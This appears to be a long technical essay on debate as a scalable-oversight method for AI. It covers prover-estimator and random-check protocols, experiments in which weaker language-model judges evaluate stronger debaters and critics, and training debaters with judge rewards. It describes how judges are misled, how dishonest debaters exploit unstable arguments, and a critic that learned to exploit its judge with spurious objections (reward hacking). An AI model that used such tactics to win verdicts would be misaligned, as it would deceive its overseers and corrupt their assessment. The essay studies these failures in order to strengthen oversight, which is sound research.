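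*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that if exactly one of Alice's answers is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob has to check them all, which splitting up the problem was supposed to avoid. It also suggests a partial remedy, in which Bob gives Alice related problems that he has constructed so that he knows the answers. For example, if Alice says that a range contains no factors of a huge number, Bob might multiply two large primes of his own and ask her to factor the result. If she can't, the judge learns that she couldn't have known whether her claim about the range was true. The essay also gives examples in which this remedy fails.

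Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in it if its conclusion were false. This requires the argument to be small, or robust enough that only a large number of errors could make its conclusion false. They compared this restriction with shrinking debate from PSPACE to MA, a class of problems whose proofs are short enough for the debaters to write out in full for a checker, as doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to do with her computation. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this small or robust.

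Later proposals for using debate have treated this as a problem that must be solved. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes its case for debate conditional on a solution to obfuscated arguments.

### Making Alice find the error

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a protocol that no longer requires Bob to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits up the claim. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the parts are to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. In the later paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate goes like this:

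1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small starting reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
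4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false, and a rule agreed in advance turns these marks into a verdict of 1 or 0 on the larger claim. Alice receives the difference between this number and Bob's earlier probability if she predicted its direction, and loses it if she predicted the opposite.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the next round is about Bob's probability for it.
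6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains or loses the difference between the judge's answer, 1 or 0, and Bob's probability.

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's. The stakes rise each round, so the judge's decision affects the payoffs most. But the judge decides only whether Bob gave one small claim too high or too low a probability.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim that requires ten sub-claims to be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the original claim a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one of the ten is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so each is 90% likely to be true. His probabilities are consistent, because a claim that requires all ten can't be true if one is false. Alice therefore gains nothing from comparing them. If she picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low,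 she gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob has kept Alice from gaining anything from the false argument, even though he hasn't found the false sub-claim. In the older debates, she would have won if nobody could find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth on average, and who needs only somewhat more computing power than she does. How much more depends heavily on how many sub-claims she uses at a time. With *q* of them, the bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which exceeds a billion when *q* is 10. The proof constructs Bob by correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

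### True arguments that the protocol rejects

A dishonest Bob can use the same probabilities against a true claim. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true. Bob again gives the original claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one sub-claim is false. His error is 1 on the original claim but only 0.1 on each sub-claim. If Alice splits a sub-claim into ten more, he can spread the 0.1 error in the same way. After three rounds he is off by only 0.001, so that is the most Alice can gain from the judge's decision, even though she has told the truth.

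To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. Start from the correct answers to the sub-claims, and let each be wrong with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the answer to the larger claim then changes with a probability of at most

ρ × ε,

however the errors are distributed. An argument that requires ten sub-claims to be true has a ρ of 10, because ten chances of 10% can be arranged so that one sub-claim is always false. By contrast, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies say so, and two thirds do. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

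With ρ set to 4 and three rounds, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/256, or about 0.004, if her argument is stable. Her unstable argument with ten sub-claims at each level earned about a quarter of that. The protocol can't distinguish the unstable argument from a false argument with one hidden error, so it rejects both.

So when Alice loses, the judge shouldn't conclude that the opposite answer is correct. She might have been right but had only an unstable argument. The protocol in effect leaves such questions undecided, although it still gives both debaters a score. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should teach her to look for one, but there may be none she can find.

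Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is natural to distrust an argument that depends on many uncertain human judgements all being exactly right. That seems reasonable for drug studies, but not for mathematical proofs, which a single wrong line can invalidate. They suggest that debaters might prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and leave the rest to debate. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out are harder to deal with, because they were long and an error in any one of many claims could undermine them. An honest debater who relied on them might well lose under the new rules too.

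### Right on average

The guarantee covers how often Alice is right over many questions. Suppose Alice chooses her best strategy knowing that Bob will adapt to it, an outcome game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. Then, under the theorem's assumptions, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is now an error level the developers choose. With ε at 1%, that is more than 95%. Developers could also tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked.

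These assumptions are strict. With ρ equal to 4, three rounds and ε at 1%, the theorem allows Alice's arguments to be unstable on at most one question in 25,600. The same limit applies to questions on which she can't answer all the sub-claims. Even then, the questions she gets wrong could all be about the same drug, because the guarantee doesn't restrict which ones they are.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, then worked with Brown-Cohen on a protocol with a guarantee for every question.

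### Checking a random paper

In the protocol that Li and colleagues designed, Bob chooses sub-claims at random:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims, and says whether each is true or false. Her answers have to add up to her overall answer under a rule agreed in advance.
2. Bob calculates whether a few errors in the sub-claims could too easily overturn the conclusion. If so, Alice loses immediately.
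3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to split that one.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer to it agrees with the judge's.

In their example, an AI agent carries out a research project in social science and claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified. The judge would accept this if a majority of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Alice says that two thirds are and do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so she must be lying about at least one sixth of them. All of those lies are among the two thirds she says are supportive, so if Bob checks one of these at random, he catches a lie with a probability of at least

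(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

Eleven independent checks would catch at least one lie about 96% of the time. Bob doesn't need to know which papers Alice is lying about, so it doesn't help her that the lies are hard to find. Bob also chose at random in the counting debate, but there four errors in 1,024 blocks were enough to make the total false.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. If just one of them doesn't, she no longer has a majority. A random check would find that one paper only 2% of the time, and to be certain, Bob would have to check all 50. The cases in between follow from the same arithmetic:

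| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 50.5% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 25.8% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 10.9% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, which depends on the sets of sub-claims whose answers, if all wrong, would reverse the conclusion. Bob chooses how likely he is to check each sub-claim so as to maximize his chance of hitting whichever of these sets he is least likely to hit. The sensitivity is 1 divided by that chance. If a conclusion requires every sub-claim to be true, any one of them could be the only lie, so the sensitivity is the number of sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the sensitivity equals their ρ, so the two protocols accept the same kinds of argument.

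If the limit is 4, Alice may argue from 66 supportive papers but not from 55. She loses with 55 even if all of them support the claim. Here too, the judge can't take her loss as evidence that the claim is false.

The savings grow with the number of rounds. If Alice splits every claim into 99 and does this three times, there are

99³ = 970,299

claims at the bottom. With a sensitivity of 4 in each round, Bob's random choices lead to a lie at least once in 4³ = 64 debates. So the number of debates needed is on the order of 64, not 970,299. To catch a false claim 95% of the time, the judge would have to run 191 of them. A single loss is enough to reject Alice's answer, because an honest Alice who can answer all her sub-claims never loses.

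This guarantee is worst-case, so it applies to each question separately and to any strategy Alice might use. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to a particular Alice. For a judge ruling on a single answer, this guarantee is much more useful than good average performance.

This depends on the judge's accuracy. In the model that Li and colleagues use, human judgement defines the correct answer to a claim at the bottom, so the judge can't be wrong. Suppose real judges make a mistake in one ruling out of a hundred, independently each time. An honest Alice would then win all 191 debates only about 15% of the time. The judge would have to allow a few losses, and would then need more debates to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

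### Why fewer checks won't do

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that debaters and judges can ask people questions but can't make use of how people arrive at their answers. If an argument has three levels and every step has a sensitivity of at least 4, being right at least 95% of the time takes at least 58 questions, including any that Bob asks while preparing his case. In doubly-efficient debate the judge may need to ask only one question, but the debaters have to work through the whole argument first.

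The proof shows that if the judge asks too few questions, there is always some set of answers that it will probably never look at and that would reverse the conclusion if they were different. If the judge misses those answers, it sees the same debate whether the claim is true or false. This limit applies even if Bob is honest and the judge can see how the entire argument fits together, as long as every claim at the bottom of the argument raises a separate question.

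Complexity theorists have got around similar limits by examining the program that produces the answers. Li and colleagues think this approach is implausible for human judgement, because somebody would have to read the "code" of a person's mind. They leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way might help. Theoretical work on debate had relied on that assumption throughout, so the limit applies to the whole approach unless an argument has further structure that debaters can use.

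### What a ruling for Alice covers

If Bob can find any error there is, as in the circuit debate, a ruling for Alice can cover all her sub-claims. The protocols for large arguments support a narrower verdict. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the statistical assumption, and the judge accepts this after eleven random checks find no errors. If she was wrong about eight of the papers, the checks had about a 24% chance of missing all eight. If she was wrong about only one, the chance of missing it was 85%. The judge has good reason to think that most of the 66 papers support the assumption, but not that all 66 do.

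If one of those papers later turns out to rest on invented data, a judge who endorsed only the conclusion has nothing to retract. It has to withdraw its verdict only when a seventeenth supportive paper is discredited, because that leaves 49. A judge who ruled that everything Alice said was true would be wrong if even one paper was bad. Under these rules, the judge should state the conclusion it endorses and say that it isn't endorsing the whole argument.

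A verdict in prover-estimator debate covers even less. Alice's reward depends partly on random draws, and the theorem allows some of her answers to be wrong. At most, the verdict means that a model trained this way answers most questions of this kind correctly, which may be true even if this answer is false.

Neither protocol can efficiently support the claim that a whole pull request is correct, if that means that every function in it is correct. With 500 functions, the claim's sensitivity is 500, so Alice loses under a limit of 4 even if her code is perfect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that she provide enough tests to show that the code works even if Bob doubts any single test. That helps only if a serious bug would make a good share of the tests fail. She could also claim only that most of the functions are correct, which the judge could check by sampling a few at random. But the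 judge could correctly accept that claim even if one of the other functions corrupts customer records.

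## Language-model judges in experiments

The proofs about debate mostly assume that the judge rules correctly on the small claim it ends up reading. Experiments with people and language models have tested how often judges get the answer right, and the early ones did this by hiding most of the evidence from the judge.

### Quotations from a story the judge cannot see

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael and colleagues, used multiple-choice questions about long texts such as short stories. Two people who had read the story argued for different answers. A human judge saw the question, the answers and the debate, but only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Earlier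 experiments with debates of one or two turns had found no benefit on questions of this kind.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions about a story. A program checked each quotation against the story and showed the judge whether the wording matched exactly. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% when they had only the question and the answers. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Both also did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

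A verified quotation shows only that the words occur in the story, so the argument built on it may still be unsound. Suppose the story contains the sentence "The captain told them the engine was dead, and only Mara believed him." A debater can quote "the engine was dead," and the program will verify it, though the captain may have been lying. As with the numbered passages in the 2019 rules, the judge needs other grounds for thinking the words true. The main ground here is that the opponent has read the story and would have quoted the rest of the sentence. If a later page shows the engine running, the judge has to withdraw any verdict that relied on the engine being dead, even though every quotation was genuine.

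Hidden passages also make it hard to tell why debate helps. The judge may reason better after hearing both sides, or may just see more of the passage. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so at least part of it comes from finding evidence. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code, logic and images. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. But without hidden information, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

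### A critic for code and puzzles

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one copy of a stronger model, the proposer, writes an answer and argues for it. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model that can see the whole problem and answer judges whether the answer is correct. The consultancy condition is the same but has no critic.

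The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems, where a correct program has to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and has to produce exactly the right output grid. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because a judge can be accurate just by approving everything when most answers are right. For each kind of answer, correct and incorrect,

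F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 80 answers out of 100 are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 80%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44, because it scores 0 on the incorrect answers.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Debate minus consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
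| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | < .001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | < .001 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | .003 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | .23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | .93 |

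Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The reported error rates imply that 22 of the 96 answers Gemini 3 Flash accepted after a consultancy were wrong, compared with 10 of the 85 it accepted after a debate. Its acceptance was better evidence that an answer was correct after a debate, but about one in eight of those accepted answers was still wrong.

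The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, which lowered its score in consultancy. With simpler instructions, the gain fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the more reliable estimate. When they also replaced the judge with a model as strong as the debaters, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. Across these versions, the score after a debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85, while the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.82. So debate added little once the judge could evaluate the answers well by itself.

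On the programming problems, showing the judge a second independent consultant did not substitute for showing it a critic. With two consultants, the larger pairing didn't improve significantly and the smaller one got 5.6 points worse.

### Claims to check and testimony

The researchers give two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to verify rather than testimony to summarise. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

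*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account by the same researchers, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case where the judge did check the critic's claim. The task was to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem, tried one trivial case, and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the higher minimum, the judge worked it out for itself and traced the program with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program failed to rule out this total, though the smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, so the judge rejected it. The judge could read the whole program both times, but the critic told it what to test.

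In another case, a program gave the right output for every *n* from 1 upwards but printed 4 for *n* = 0, where the answer is 1. The critic pointed out the error at *n* = 0 but misstated what the program printed. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for *n* = 0. It approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Elasky and colleagues count this as treating the critic's speech as testimony, but the word doesn't fit very well. The judge dismissed the critic's correct objection based on a check it had made up, rather than taking the critic's word for it. They seem to use "testimony" for any case where the judge responds to a speech without testing it, whether it agrees or disagrees.

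The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge did its own work, for example by tracing the code or deriving the rule. The judges that benefited from debate did their own work in 88% to 100% of their correct verdicts in consultancy and 91% to 100% in debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and to 16% when it saw only the critic's first statement. For Qwen3-4B, the corresponding rates were 67%, 53% and 25%. No person checked Claude's labels. Each rate is also uncertain by 10 to 13 points, but that margin can't account for gpt-oss-20B's fall from 82% to 31%.

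A judge that reaches the right verdict without checking is entitled to it only if the speaker is reliable, which may well be the case. In the three successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic, about what it would have scored by copying the critic every time. We can't tell from the scores whether checking produced the gains, so the case that it did rests on the transcripts. The two conditions also failed together in the unsuccessful pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge, so even a diligent judge had little to gain from listening to it.

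Copying the critic was also safer here than it would be in the situations debate is meant for, because these critics chose their own side and nobody had trained them to win. Even so, one critic rejected a correct program after skipping a step in its trace, and repeated the faulty trace when the proposer pointed out the omission. A judge relying on testimony would have had to choose between two confident speakers.

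A judge's own checking can also go wrong. In one debate, both sides rightly agreed that a program was correct. The judge decided that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line above the supposed bug prevented this. Its instructions had told it to construct its own test, and it apparently invented the bug while doing so.

### Taking out the rebuttals

The researchers also removed every speech after the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, the scores did not change significantly, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Removing the speeches cut the cost of a Claude debate from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle.

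In the theory, later rounds matter because they lead the judge to a claim small enough to check. Here, the critic's first statement often already contained such a claim, like the one about trees with three nodes. The result is a good reason to use a single critique when judging short programs. It applies much less to a hundred-page report, where the first objection may be too large to check. It also concerns only the verdicts, and rebuttals might still help in training.

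### What counts as a correct answer

Researchers need to know the right verdict to score a judge, but the tests they usually rely on can be wrong. In an earlier experiment on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the same team found that after a debate, judges approved 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The team traced this to faulty tasks. One task required a series of dates including both the first and last day, which is ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the test was written for nine. The judge approved both debaters' programs, which returned ten dates, but they failed the test. The team audited the benchmark and found at least one problem in 646 of its 1,140 tasks.

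A judge that says such a program is correct might mean that the program does what the instructions say or that it will pass the tests. If the judge means the first, it doesn't have to retract its ruling because of the failed test.

In trial debates about mathematics, models sometimes reached the right final number through an unjustified step that the critic did not challenge. Elasky and colleagues found that this also happened on recently released olympiad problems. The judge had to rule only on the final number, so its verdict was correct and did not commit it to any of the reasoning. Readers therefore can't take the verdict as approval of the proof.

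### Debates about facts the judge cannot look up

Unlike a judge of code, who can trace the program, the judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* weren't allowed to consult other sources and had only the debaters' word for most facts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated subjects such as black-hole images and supersonic aircraft, taking three turns each, and the judges said before and after each debate which debater's statement they believed. In the aircraft debate, one copy said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The other said that the government had funded exploratory research and dropped it as unviable.

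About half the human judges started with a false general belief about the subject, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers chose this balance so that they could see debate mislead people as well as correct them. The model judges in this comparison started with whatever they already knew:

| Judge | Condition | Right before | Right after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
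| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | .041 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

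Claude Sonnet 4 switched from the true statement to the false one in 17 of its 190 verdicts after debates, and from the false one to the true one in 5. This is suggestive, but the *p*-values for GPT-5.2 (.044) and Claude Sonnet 4 (.068) are too close to treat one model's change as real and the other's as noise. The paper's title also makes the models sound worse than they were. All the proprietary models ended up much more accurate than the people, presumably because they already knew many of the facts, so debate had little to correct.

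Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy slipped. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debates. Among judges who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in a group, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who put their confidence at 85 or higher.

The researchers also instructed model judges to hold a true or a false general belief. After a consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4 moved towards whatever the consultant argued, falling from 92% to 75% when it started with true beliefs and rising from 11% to 21% when it started with false ones. After a debate, it moved slightly towards its starting belief, from 91% to 93% and from 13% to 8%, but neither change was statistically significant. Perhaps a judge that hears two conflicting accounts and can't check either falls back on what it already believed. Other models didn't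 all follow this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% when it started with false beliefs.

Adding judges helped people more than it helped models. When the researchers combined the votes of three people who had read the same debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (*p* = .028). Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49% to 44% when they had to reach a consensus, while groups of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64% by deliberating. A consensus also makes it less clear which judges vouch for the verdict, because a judge that gave in to the others has endorsed a ruling it would have rejected by itself.

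### Two experts who come to agree

Debaters might be able to settle a dispute that a weak judge can't. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two stronger models answer hard multiple-choice questions independently, and kept the 620 questions on which the models disagreed and one was right. In the new protocol, the models look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. In each of up to five turns, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

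On average, the judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with debate, in which neither model could change its answer. But debate was an easy condition to beat. Judges got 57.0% in double consultancy, where each model argues for its own answer without hearing the other. The results also differed greatly between the two pairs of experts:

| Experts | Judge alone | Debate | Double consultancy | Disagreement resolution | Better expert alone |
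|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 64.9% |

With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the new protocol did worse than double consultancy, and always siding with Claude would have beaten both protocols. Only the other pair got more questions right together than its better member did alone. All these figures come from questions the experts disagreed on, so they don't show how the protocols would do on questions in general.

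The two experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. Although it read their exchange, its verdict was almost entirely a report of what they had agreed on. When both experts had settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never corrected the error.

The 2019 rules let the judge accept whatever both debaters accept, which can lead the judge to accept a false claim when an honest debater is mistaken. Jiang and colleagues assume that their experts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are broadly honest, and instructed them to look for the truth, yet when the two models came to agree, they were wrong about four times in ten. The questions were hard, so two models will presumably be wrong less often on most of the claims that neither disputes in an ordinary debate.

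With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with disagreement resolution than with debate, while stronger judges scored about 3 points higher with debate. This is probably because judges who can follow the argument learn from watching the experts challenge each other, while judges who can't follow it do better when the experts resolve their disagreement first.

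### Would a judge accept what follows from its verdict?

Accuracy scores don't show whether a judge that calls a claim true will then accept what the claim says. None of these experiments asked a judge about the consequences of its ruling.

The experiment on prior beliefs came closest to testing consistency. After the debate about American policy in the 1970s, some judges were instead asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight. Someone who now believed there had been a market for supersonic travel should find the commercial flight more plausible. People were right on such questions 58.4% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the benefit of debate carries over, but the evidence is weak because the result wasn't significantly better than guessing. The experiment also doesn't test consistency, because these judges never ruled on the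 debated statement and a ban in the 1970s doesn't imply anything definite about a crash in 2000.

The code experiments give some reason to expect inconsistency. When Gemini 3.1 Pro served as both proposer and critic, the critic rejected 30% of the proposer's answers. Researchers call it a failure of generator-validator consistency when a model rejects its own answers on checking them. The inconsistency was useful here because nearly all of the rejected answers were wrong, but it shows that what a model asserts in one role is a poor guide to what it will say in another, such as judging.

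A direct test could use verdicts like the one on the program that failed for *n* = 0. After the judge rules that the program is correct, researchers would ask it what the program prints for *n* = 0 and what it should print. A judge that answers "4" and "1" can withdraw its verdict or say that it meant only that the program works for larger numbers. If it does neither, it has kept the verdict while denying something the verdict implies. Researchers would count how often this happens. If the true rate were 10%, an estimate from 200 rulings would usually be within about four percentage points of it.

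Experimenters would also need to ask judges about parts of the claim they hadn't read. One group of judges could read a full report before ruling, while another saw only the debate and a label such as "Report B." Both groups would then read a sentence from the report and say whether they accepted it. If judges in the second group rejected false sentences but still called the report true, they would be accepting less commitment than Grice's speaker, who admitted to having been wrong.

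It also matters whether the follow-up questions come in the same conversation as the ruling. In a new conversation, a model usually has no record of its ruling, so the test would show only whether it tends to reach compatible answers. In the same conversation, it can see the ruling and may defend it just to sound consistent. To check for this, researchers could insert a verdict the judge never gave into the transcript and ask the same questions. If the judge defended the planted verdict as firmly as its own, its consistency would come from the text in front of it rather than from whatever led it to rule.

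## Verdicts as training rewards and as evidence of safety

When researchers use reinforcement learning to train a model on debates, they turn the judge's verdict into a number, regardless of what the judge meant by it. A learning algorithm then uses the number to make some answers more likely and others less likely. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. If six votes are in her favour, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

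The reward of 0.75 applies to everything Alice wrote, including private reasoning that neither Bob nor the judge sees. Because the judge rules only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step can get as high a reward as a sound one.

### What the reward reinforces

Suppose a user asks about a software update, and Alice has to say whether it fixes a login bug and whether it works on older phones. The judge checks only what she says about the bug. At first she gets each point right half the time, so four kinds of answer are equally common. A common training method compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, which here is 0.5:

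| Login claim (checked) | Phone claim (unread) | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1 | +0.5 |
| True | False | 1 | +0.5 |
| False | True | 0 | −0.5 |
| False | False | 0 | −0.5 |

If Alice is right about the bug and wrong about the phones, training makes that whole answer more likely, including the false claim. But it makes the fully correct answer more likely by the same amount, so over many debates she learns to be right about the bug and is still right about the phones only half the time.

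It's worse if the false claim helps her win. Say the update doesn't work on older phones. An answer that includes this has fewer words left to explain the login fix, so the explanation is less clear, and the judge accepts the answer 80% of the time. The judge accepts the false answer 90% of the time, so training now favours it.

Bob can reverse this. If he exposes the false phone claim with probability *q*, and the judge then always rejects the answer, the false answer earns 0.9 × (1 − *q*) on average. This is less than 0.8 when

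*q* > 1 − 0.8/0.9,

or about 11%. So training can teach Alice to tell the truth about the phones even if the judge ignores them in most debates, as long as Bob brings them up often enough. In the debates where he doesn't, the judge still rewards a false answer.

If every answer to a question gets the same reward, Alice learns nothing from that question. This is one reason Demski wanted a judge that gives useful feedback while the debaters are still bad.

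### Does a reward assert anything?

Giving a mistaken verdict in training might be like giving a dog a biscuit for sitting when it only crouched. The trainer has made a mistake but hasn't told anyone anything false. The verdict also doesn't do what Brandom thought an assertion does, because the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters without drawing any conclusion about older phones or asking the judge for a reason. If nobody else sees the verdict, the judge seems to have committed itself to nothing.

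Rewards also don't behave much like assertions. If we add 10 to every reward in the table, the differences from the average stay the same, and so does the training. But if 1 meant "this answer is correct" and 0 meant "this answer is wrong," it would be hard to say what the new rewards, 11 and 10, meant. In some experiments, the judge doesn't write a verdict. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, calculates the judge's score from the probabilities the judge gives to a single token, which is a word or part of a word.

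A reward can work even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. It rejects most of the correct answers, but their average reward is still three times as high, so training favours them. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment, also on mathematics problems, in which the answers became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They note that the model could already solve most of the problems and think this is why the experimenters limited the length of its reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to reason within that limit.

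The DeepMind judge writes out its reasons, and its votes look like assertions. But if it votes six times that Alice's answer is correct and twice that it isn't, it has given both verdicts, and the 0.75 share of votes for her answer isn't stated in any one of them.

This is a better case for denying commitment than Grice's, because the person who vouched for the policeman was at least talking to somebody. The reply is that developers use the number because they expect it to track whether the answer is right. They then release a model that many such numbers have shaped, and people act on its answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a shorter account also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that people would design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging the answers themselves. Once the model is in use, the developers keep only Alice's first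 answer from the debate. A user therefore gets an answer that no judge has looked at, and if it's wrong, the obvious place to complain is to the developers.

If the judge was never committed to its verdict, any commitment the developers have is their own. It is also to a different claim, that the model is right about as often as they have led people to expect. They aren't committed to each answer they rewarded, such as a false one about older phones, and one bad verdict in training doesn't show that the model is less reliable than they suggested. Similarly, a company that sells bathroom scales doesn't assert what any customer weighs, but it is responsible if one scale in five is ten kilos out. Developers who release a model with no claim about its reliability have committed themselves to much less, although they may still be to blame for the harm it does.

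### Training against a judge that can be fooled

Developers are entitled to call their model reliable only if learning to win verdicts makes it more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. But the researchers assigned the debaters their answers, half of which were wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would learn to choose right answers for itself.

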